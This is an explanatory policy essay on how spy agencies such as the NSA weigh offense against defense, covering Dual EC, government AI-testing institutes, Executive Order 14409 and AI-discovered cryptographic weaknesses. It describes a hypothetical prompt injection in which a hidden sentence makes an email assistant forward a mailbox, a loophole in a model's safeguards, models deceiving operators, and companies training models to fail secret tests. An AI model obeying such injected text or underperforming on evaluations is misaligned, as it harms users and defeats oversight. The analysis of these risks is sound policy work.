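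Felten thought NIST could easily have prevented the Dual EC backdoor by choosing new points for the standard in a public ceremony. The standard already included a method for generating points that anyone could verify were random. NIST required people who wanted their own points to use this method, but did not require it of the NSA. A similar explanation of how NIST's elliptic curves were chosen would have prevented years of suspicion about them. Those curves now look sound, but in 2014 Felten recommended replacing them because nobody could rule out that the NSA had chosen weak ones.

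He also suggested a repair that would have worked no matter who chose the points. Dual EC could have passed each output through a one-way function before releasing it. An attacker who saw only a hash of the full x-coordinate of sQ would have to try about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities instead of 65,536.

The one-way step would have been better protection than a ceremony in a case like Juniper's, where intruders replaced the company's constant with their own. Their constant would have been useless unless they had also removed that step. Juniper's second generator would have given similar protection if it had ever run.

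Cerf said NIST should follow the model of the open competition that chose AES. Competitors have good reason to look for faults in each other's designs, so Dual EC, which was slow and biased and relied on unexplained numbers, would have had little chance of winning.

A competition still needs a competent judge. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, also invited public proposals for DES, but it had no cryptographers on its staff and had to rely on the NSA to assess them. A competition also doesn't settle how people should use the winner. ML-KEM came out of an open competition, and the current dispute is over whether to use it alone.

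None of these remedies would have covered Crypto AG, or the commercial products that the NSA paid to weaken, because those arrangements were private. For such cases, the presidential panel wanted a public commitment that the NSA would not demand changes to any product to make spying easier. Clarke and colleagues added that the NSA had made clear it made no such demands. Yet the agency's 2013 budget included money for inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems. Perhaps the NSA distinguished between demanding a change and paying for one. Such a commitment offers little protection unless an inspector can read the agency's contracts with companies.

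## Who tests advanced AI models for the US and British governments

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced AI models in late 2023. Both countries put them in civilian departments, separate from the intelligence agencies, much as the President's Review Group had wanted the NSA's defenders to be separate from its spies. In June 2026 Donald Trump gave the NSA a role in the American work. Under his Executive Order 14409, the agency's director decides how good an AI model must be at hacking before the government asks to see it early.

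### Two institutes and their changing names

Britain's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said at the time that it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It dropped less of its earlier work than the new name suggests, because it still studies whether AI systems could escape human control.

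The institute has had links to GCHQ from the start. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, and the institute works with the NCSC, GCHQ's protective arm. Outsiders can't tell how much the agency influences the institute's tests, but many of the results are public. Digital Today describes the institute's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The institute also tested GPT-5.5 in a simulated company network, where a complete break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. No model broke into a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute has also published hacking results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2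 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The American institute belongs to NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, removing "safety" from the title. According to MeriTalk, he indicated that the center would not abandon safety, but he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". National security still became its main subject. According to the center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page uses a newer name because Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

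The change from safety to security matters because the two terms cover different risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives making AI follow human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. An office concerned only with outside threats could ignore a model that deceived its developer.

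CAISI has always had some connection to the intelligence agencies. NIST says CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" but lists the intelligence community among CAISI's partners. CAISI also oversees a task force on national security testing that has included the NSA since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements allow tests in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026). CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but didn't provide for publishing the test results.

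It is also a small and unsettled office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that one director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days in April, and that the next, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has filled in since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the center's findings, while others hope that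 the president's attention will bring it more money. Either way, CAISI is poorly placed to dispute the NSA's technical judgments, much as NIST was in the 1980s.

### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order deals with testing. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NIST only had to be consulted.

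Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark, or secret set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the head of CISA, two White House officials and others from the Department of War. NIST isn't on that list. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result.

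The clause is less clear about who decides whether a particular model is above the threshold. Most commentators assume the NSA's director does. On a strict reading, the director only sets the threshold, and under clause (b) developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is above it. The difference may be small in practice, since the NSA helps run the tests.

The British results show how much depends on where the NSA sets the threshold. If it covered any model that completed the 32-step break-in at least twice in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 would just qualify, but it would not if the NSA required three successes. Chance also matters, since a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would succeed at least twice in only about 62 percent of such tests. A developer would want to know how many attempts the testers allowed and which tools they gave the model, but the order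 doesn't entitle anyone to that information.

Under the voluntary arrangement in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

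The 30-day window ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A company that planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on May 31 could give the government access from May 1 and wait until July to sell it to everyone else. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the window as 30 days before publication, which leaves out the earlier release to partners.

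The order doesn't settle what the NSA may do with a model during those weeks. It allows for conditions on "use" and nondisclosure but doesn't write them. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. If a model can find the flaw in the hospital's router, the NSA could therefore find it up to a month before the router's maker gets the same model as a trusted partner. A new flaw would have to go through the VEP, but section 3 doesn't mention that process or stop the NSA from searching for flaws to use in its own operations. (Section 2 separately creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.)

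No clause defines who qualifies as a trusted partner. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, so the hospital in Ohio might eventually benefit, but it has no way to apply.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models. The clause limits only that section, so the government keeps any powers it has under other laws.

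### Why the NSA might be the right judge

The NSA employs people who break into well-defended networks, so they should be able to tell whether a model's attack would work outside a laboratory. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI to publish more, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Testing without such expertise has a bad precedent, since NIST had no elliptic curve experts when it had to judge Dual EC and trusted the NSA's word.

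The agency also has secrets that would make good test questions. Published flaws are a poor test of whether a model can discover new ones, because the model's training data may have included them. A zero-day that only the NSA knows about avoids this problem, but the NSA couldn't publish the question without revealing the flaw. Nobody outside the government knows whether the benchmark includes any real zero-days.

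Publishing the tests could help attackers in other ways. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is one of the order's sharpest critics, but she accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also makes cheating harder, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail only those and so avoid the label.

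These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the passing mark or the results. Britain's institute has published hacking scores for named American models, and criminals could learn much the same by trying the models themselves.

Supporters also point out that the arrangement is quick. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and Trump refused to sign it. His adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer", because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

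### Secret criteria and a spy agency as examiner

Some critics doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, wrote of the NSA's role: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but the label could frighten customers or attract the attention of officials with other powers. A company that disagreed with it would have no way to appeal.

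Hickok is more concerned about the public. She contrasts the benchmark with drug and car testing, where regulators publish at least some criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a role in checking the results. Members of the intelligence committees could still ask for secret briefings, but the order provides for nothing on AI models comparable to the published figures that Congress already requires on flaws disclosed through the VEP. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI for their use. The suspicion of NIST's elliptic curves suggests that she may be right even if the NSA's judgments are sound.

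In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. She would keep the tests unpublished but have research centers funded by the Department of War, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, assess the standards. Agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

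Publishing those qualifications would reveal almost nothing secret and would let a hospital know whether to apply. The outside assessors are a less certain remedy. Liu argues that they would have no stake in the result because AI developers don't fund them, but the Pentagon does, and the NSA sponsors one of her four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such centers could catch an honest mistake in a benchmark, but they would be less likely to report that the NSA had set the threshold to suit its own hackers.

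In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, mainly asks whether the agencies can do the work. It says little against secrecy or the choice of the NSA. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the NSA had lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the government and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the company could apparently release the model anyway, though it might then face retaliation.

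The NSA, CISA and the Treasury officially share the job of designing the tests. If CISA has lost much of its expertise and the Treasury never had much outside banking, the NSA will probably do most of the technical work, and the other two will have little basis for disagreeing with it.

### The reported order to stop publishing

Critics often cite a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The report comes from a June 9, 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Amrith Ramkumar, which Budd (2026) cites in a footnote. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the newspaper that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order.

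Later accounts made this sound more final. Hickok wrote that the government was censoring CAISI's work. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI "resume publishing", and Khanna asked Lutnick why its reports had been blocked. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI's website is inconsistent with a complete ban, because it includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the *Journal*'s story. In July CAISI (2026) and the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits.

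Perhaps the pause applied only to American models. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, the two institutes had published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But this is an inference, and it doesn't explain a gap in CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models. Khanna says they reportedly leave out propaganda and censorship, although under Trump's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

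Reports of the instruction to pause come from anonymous sources, but anyone can see some of the gaps in what CAISI publishes. No public evidence shows that the NSA asked for the pause. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

### A framework that few people have read

The government began restricting models before the new system existed. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order had given Commerce only an advisory role in testing. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees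 that this was "not our preferred long term model". The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request, so the pressure is documented. It is a reasonable inference that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon. In the public accounts of both episodes, Commerce and the White House made the decisions, and the NSA had no visible part. The episodes are therefore evidence of political control over releases, but offer little evidence of how a spy agency behaves when it evaluates models.

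The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials briefed invited companies in private. Semafor reported concern in the industry that other firms might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. If those firms include a capable newcomer, the secrecy will have weakened the defense it was meant to protect.

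The document was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, reported that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain. If American companies could no longer give the AI Security Institute their models before release, the institute would have to wait until everyone else had them, which would be too late to warn British hospitals in advance.

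Proposals in Congress would replace some of this secrecy with legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 House bill, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July 2026, combines transparency rules with independent audits and security tests for the most advanced models. According to Tech Policy Press, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at rules for restricting models. It thinks presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, provided that they must disclose each use and companies can challenge it in court.

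As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that the government keep its hacking tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on a model's computing power or general abilities, and update it as models improve. A developer would then know whether to expect a review, though not whether its model would get the label. This would only partly answer Koopman's complaint, but outsiders could notice if the government reviewed one company's models and ignored similar ones from a competitor.

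## What AI companies report to security agencies

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them, and these tests can reveal real weaknesses. A company that finds a flaw in a router can tell the router's maker. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is harder to report, because thousands of makers may use the cipher and none of them can fix it with a patch. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The NSA therefore knew about the weaknesses before the public did, and could use that knowledge to warn people or to spy on them.

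### Gold Eagle and the flaws in software

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for ordinary software flaws, under Executive Order 14409. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders which flaws to fix first (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Gold Eagle probably relies on VINCE, a reporting system that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Someone whose AI model found the router flaw would report it to a central hub, where staff would check it and judge how urgent it was.

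The NSA's part in Gold Eagle is unclear. Muncaster names the government partners as CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A hub that collects flaws before makers have patched them is also a list of zero-days. If the NSA's spies could read it, they would not have to find or buy those flaws themselves.

Most published doubts about Gold Eagle concern whether it will speed up repairs. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the program "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more repairs to make than they could finish. CISA keeps a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers have already used, and federal agencies were missing deadlines to fix flaws on it. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's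 promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations set priorities. Slow repairs also matter to the conflict between spying and protection, because a spy can still use a reported flaw against a hospital until the hospital installs the patch.

*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had exposed flaws in the American government's own secret systems. The government has a strong reason to want such flaws fixed. But a foreign ministry may run the same software, so a model that finds flaws in an American network can also help spies get into the ministry's. It has not been publicly established whether any agency has used Mythos against foreign networks.

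### The warning of December 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

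On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

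The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results Anthropic had published that Monday. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

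On December 5, the companies answered one of those questions in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them "promptly", and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They did not name any cipher, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were or how long the NSA had the information before it warned the public.

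The vague warnings caused some alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that people didn't need to hoard food.

Anthropic showed its lattice results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, then published them, and within days anyone could read the panel's opinion. For the other weaknesses, outsiders can rely only on what the companies and agencies say. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critical account, the independent security expert Soghoian (2026) says that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

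### Which ciphers, and how badly

The best public clue is a list in the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for algorithms that the agency's rules don't approve, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. That covers P-256 and X25519, which use numbers of about 256 bits and protect much of the web. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, takes this to mean that someone has broken an elliptic-curve system. He quotes Valsorda, who noticed that the list doesn't single out RSA.

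The list alone is weak evidence because the NSA's rules already excluded P-256, so the same list could have appeared if nobody had found anything. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Schneier later said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which is better evidence, though the source is anonymous. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. It is reasonable to infer a weakness in 256-bit curves from this evidence, but a weakness in RSA is only a suspicion.

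Schneier also warned that cryptographers call a cipher "broken" once an attack beats the best known method, even if the attack is still far too slow to use. The best published attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve of n bits takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is 2¹²⁸ for P-256. A computer taking a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years.

Suppose a hypothetical new attack needed only 2 to the power n/3 steps. Breaking P-256 would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps, or a year and a half on the same computer, while breaking P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸. The NSA could sensibly keep P-384 and drop P-256. But a much weaker attack that cut P-256 to 2¹²⁰ steps would also count as a break, even though it would still take about 42 billion years.

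The insiders' behavior gives some idea of the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing the switch of their own systems to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important British systems, and Whitehouse expected only states, not criminals, to be able to exploit the discovery. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this is limited reassurance because the companies are deliberately keeping the evidence secret.

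If 256-bit curves are weak, Bernstein's case for hybrids is also somewhat weaker, because the main hybrid uses X25519 as its older layer. The NSA nevertheless tells operators who need a hybrid how to configure one. Valsorda reads this as a reversal of all the agency's earlier advice, made in a hurry because the X25519 hybrid is already so widely available. That slightly overstates the change, since the NSA's earlier rules allowed hybrids where a protocol required them.

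### Time to repair or time to spy

People who trust the arrangement see it as ordinary responsible disclosure. Replacing a cipher takes years, and publishing the attack first would help criminals and foreign states more than it would help the hospital. The companies say they look for weaknesses before releasing a model so that defenders have time to act. VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking" and reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

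The NSA's public warning is the best evidence that it cares about more than spying. Foreign ministries read the agency's press releases too, and any ministry that changes its encryption in response becomes harder to spy on. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept the companies' report secret.

Critics can answer that the warning protects only future messages. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and it presumably does the same. If a ministry moves to ML-KEM in 2027, the cables it sent in 2024 are still in somebody's archive, protected only by the old method. The agency could therefore give the public good advice and still use the discovery to read traffic it had already collected. How much it could read depends on how bad the weakness is, which outsiders can't assess. No public evidence shows that it has read anything this way.

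Keeping the method secret probably gives defenders some time, but withholding the cipher's name seems to have gained them very little, because Valsorda and Schneier published their guess within about a day. Meanwhile, the hospital's technicians don't know whether to replace their equipment this month or wait for the next budget. Soghoian fears that many organizations will rush the change and break important systems.

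He also asks whether the NSA already knew, though for now that is only a suspicion. If it did, and kept quiet in order to spy, everyone lost the chance to start moving to post-quantum encryption earlier and do it more cheaply. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but someone in GCHQ's protective arm wouldn't necessarily know what American codebreakers had found. The NSA's approved list already left out P-256, which might suggest prior knowledge, but a preference for longer keys would explain the omission just as well.

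### Whether the VEP covers a company's discovery

If an NSA mathematician had found these weaknesses, the government would at least have had to consider whether the VEP applied. The rules are less clear when a company finds them. Unlike the 2010 rules, the 2017 charter covers only flaws that the government discovers, and someone could argue that a flaw Anthropic reports does not count. The exemption for nondisclosure agreements might also apply, since Executive Order 14409 allows for such agreements when companies share unreleased models.

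This gap may do little harm when the finding is a software flaw. The VEP restrains only the government, so Anthropic can tell the router's maker directly, whatever the board would have decided. The danger is greater if Anthropic tells only the government, or if officials persuade it to wait.

A weakness in a cipher has no such simple fix, and Soghoian thinks the VEP probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Even the charter's rule on NSA-approved ciphers might not cover P-256, which isn't on the agency's current list. In December the companies and the government decided between themselves what to disclose. Nobody has said publicly whether the Equities Review Board took part.

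The companies are also not entirely free to disagree. The government had already forced Anthropic to restrict two of its models in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A company that needs the government's goodwill to sell its next model has a good reason not to publish a discovery that the NSA wants kept secret.

### The NSA's plan for a first look

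According to two anonymous sources in a December 6 Reuters story, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result that AI companies produce (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Other proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial customers can do with AI models in this field. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

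The sources also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking research is a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Giving the NSA a first look makes sense if it can keep the results from rivals long enough to fix the weaknesses. That depends on how quickly others would find them, and Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately and within months of each other, which suggests that a capable lab doesn't need much luck to find such weaknesses, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind.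 If that is right, the pause at Anthropic has already used up most of the lead.

The companies hinted at the same objection in their joint statement, which cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to help. AI companies employ foreign cryptographers, and one source said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

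A long pause also hurts defense. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied than the ones they replace, and so might be more vulnerable to AI. The sensible response is to attack them as hard as possible before every hospital depends on them. Anthropic's lattice papers did some of that work. If the pause covers research on ML-KEM as well as on elliptic curves, some of the best testers of ML-KEM will have stopped testing it while the world is moving to it.

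Wheatley quotes Soghoian's more basic complaint, that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Giving the agency a first look would be easier to justify if it had to pass each result to NIST within a fixed time, like the deadlines Google's Project Zero sets for software makers.

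## Whether the record in cryptography carries over to AI safety

Soghoian's complaint about the sword and the shield concerned code-breaking, but it could apply to AI safety work as a whole. The argument by analogy has three steps:

1. Security institutions have sacrificed public safety for an advantage in attack.
2. AI safety work produces knowledge that attackers can use, such as what a model can do and where its safeguards fail.
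3. The incentives and secrecy that shaped decisions about ciphers and software flaws will also shape decisions about AI.

If all of this is true, safety goals housed in those institutions will give way when they conflict with operations.

The record supports only a weaker version of the first step, that agencies sometimes put offense ahead of defense. The NSA apparently planted a backdoor in Dual EC and kept the flaw behind ETERNALBLUE secret, but it also helped protect DES and repaired SHA-0. So the analogy can show at most that agencies will sometimes put offense ahead of AI safety. It also offers little evidence about purely defensive agencies such as Germany's BSI.

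### What safety tests teach an attacker

To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, a tester has to get it to try. A thorough test therefore produces working instructions for an attack and a record of any tricks that got past the model's safeguards, both of which a spy could use.

One such trick has already affected policy. The Brennan Center writes that the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, apparently because another company warned it about a loophole in the model's limits on finding software flaws. The government cut off foreigners' access, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to exploit the loophole quietly. American agencies also needed a loophole less because, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon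 already allowed offensive cyber operations in January.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on June 5, brings the testing and use of AI in national security closer together. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The memorandum also calls for national security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay". Its public text does not bar testers from passing what they learn to the NSA's hackers.

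The second step is weaker for other kinds of safety work. A method for detecting when a model deceives its operator mainly helps operators, and a study of whether a hospital's model gives some patients worse advice does not help spies.

### Misuse and the flaw that everyone shares

Whether the third step holds depends on the danger. Misuse, meaning harm people cause by using AI or exploiting its weaknesses, most resembles the old cases.

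Suppose the hospital in Ohio uses an AI assistant to sort its email, and a foreign ministry uses the same assistant to summarize cables. An NSA tester discovers that a certain sentence, hidden in an incoming message, makes the assistant forward everything in the mailbox to a stranger. The NSA then faces the same choice as with the router, and the secret is just as vulnerable to theft and rediscovery.

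But a company that runs the assistant on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, while many hospitals install router patches late or never. Telling the developer about a flaw in the assistant would therefore help the hospital more than telling the manufacturer about a flaw in the router.

A customer that runs its own copy of a model may have to wait longer for a fix. Anthropic can't alter a Claude model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems and has to train a new one to replace it. An agency using such a copy would also be exposed to the hidden sentence, which gives it its own reason to report the problem.

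It is unclear whether such a sentence would count as a vulnerability under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. There is no public case of an agency keeping a flaw of this kind secret in order to spy, so the danger is an inference from how agencies have handled software flaws.

Security agencies share the public's interest in keeping dangerous models away from criminals. But an agency can sincerely support strict safeguards on everyone else's models while asking for looser ones on its own, much as under "nobody but us" it could support strong ciphers that it expected to get around. Looser safeguards can also have legitimate uses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to let the agency do its job.

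### Loss of control

A model that deceives its operators or pursues its own goals endangers whoever runs it, so an agency has much less reason to leave the defect unfixed.

The game that Moore and colleagues used for software flaws gives a rough idea of the difference. Replace the 1 that a state gained by holding a flaw alone with *a*, the value of being the only one to know about a defect in an AI model, and let δ again stand for the losses while the defect remains. If the two states are equally skilled and the rival always keeps quiet, keeping quiet pays when

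¼(*a* − δ) > ½δ, which means *a* > 3δ.

For the router flaw, *a* is 1, so an agency that ignores the hospital's losses keeps the flaw secret. For a model that deceives its operators, *a* may be close to zero, because knowing about the defect doesn't give the agency access to anybody's files. If the agency runs the same model, it can't ignore δ either, so even a completely selfish agency would want the defect repaired.

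An agency might still repair only its own copy of a model. Commanders ordered secret repairs before soldiers and civilians shared the same products, and government versions of AI models, such as the Claude Gov models that the Pentagon has used since March 2025, could let them do so again. DES is a precedent, since IBM protected it against differential cryptanalysis while the designers of FEAL-8 knew nothing about the attack. An agency that learned what makes a Chinese model act against its operators might even try to cause this, and *a* would then no longer be close to zero.

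Unlike a weak Japanese cipher, an AI system that escaped its developer's control in Beijing might threaten Americans. The case for sharing fixes therefore depends on how far such a failure would spread. Someone who expects AI failures to stay local should expect agencies to keep more secrets about them than someone who fears a general loss of control would.

Agencies also have to trust the models they use, just as the NSA has to trust AES with its own secrets. At a hearing in May 2026, the appeals judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Researchers worried about loss of control want something similar.

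Steerability, in the memorandum's definition, means being able to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". The definition doesn't say whose objectives, or whether they are good ones. A model that read every American's email exactly as its operators wished would pass this test perfectly. (The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance in a separate clause.)

Haste could also weaken the agencies' interest in trustworthy models. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 puts speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) argues that the memorandum and Executive Order 14409 mark a turn toward caution, because they call for rigorous testing. The text supports both readings. An official who believes China is about to field a better system may accept a model that would otherwise need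 another year of tests.

### Surveillance, bias and weapons

Some of the harms that people fear from AI don't require a defect, because an agency can cause them with a model that works as intended. The agency gets the benefit, while somebody else suffers most of the harm.

Suppose an agency uses a model to look for 1,000 dangerous people among 100 million citizens. The model correctly flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. The agency gets 990 good leads, along with about 100,000 innocent people whom it may investigate. If the errors fall mostly on one ethnic or religious group, that group suffers most of the harm. The agency loses some time on bad leads, but it has much less reason to reduce the errors than the people it wrongly suspects. This is Anderson's problem, in which Alice guards a system but Bob suffers when it fails.

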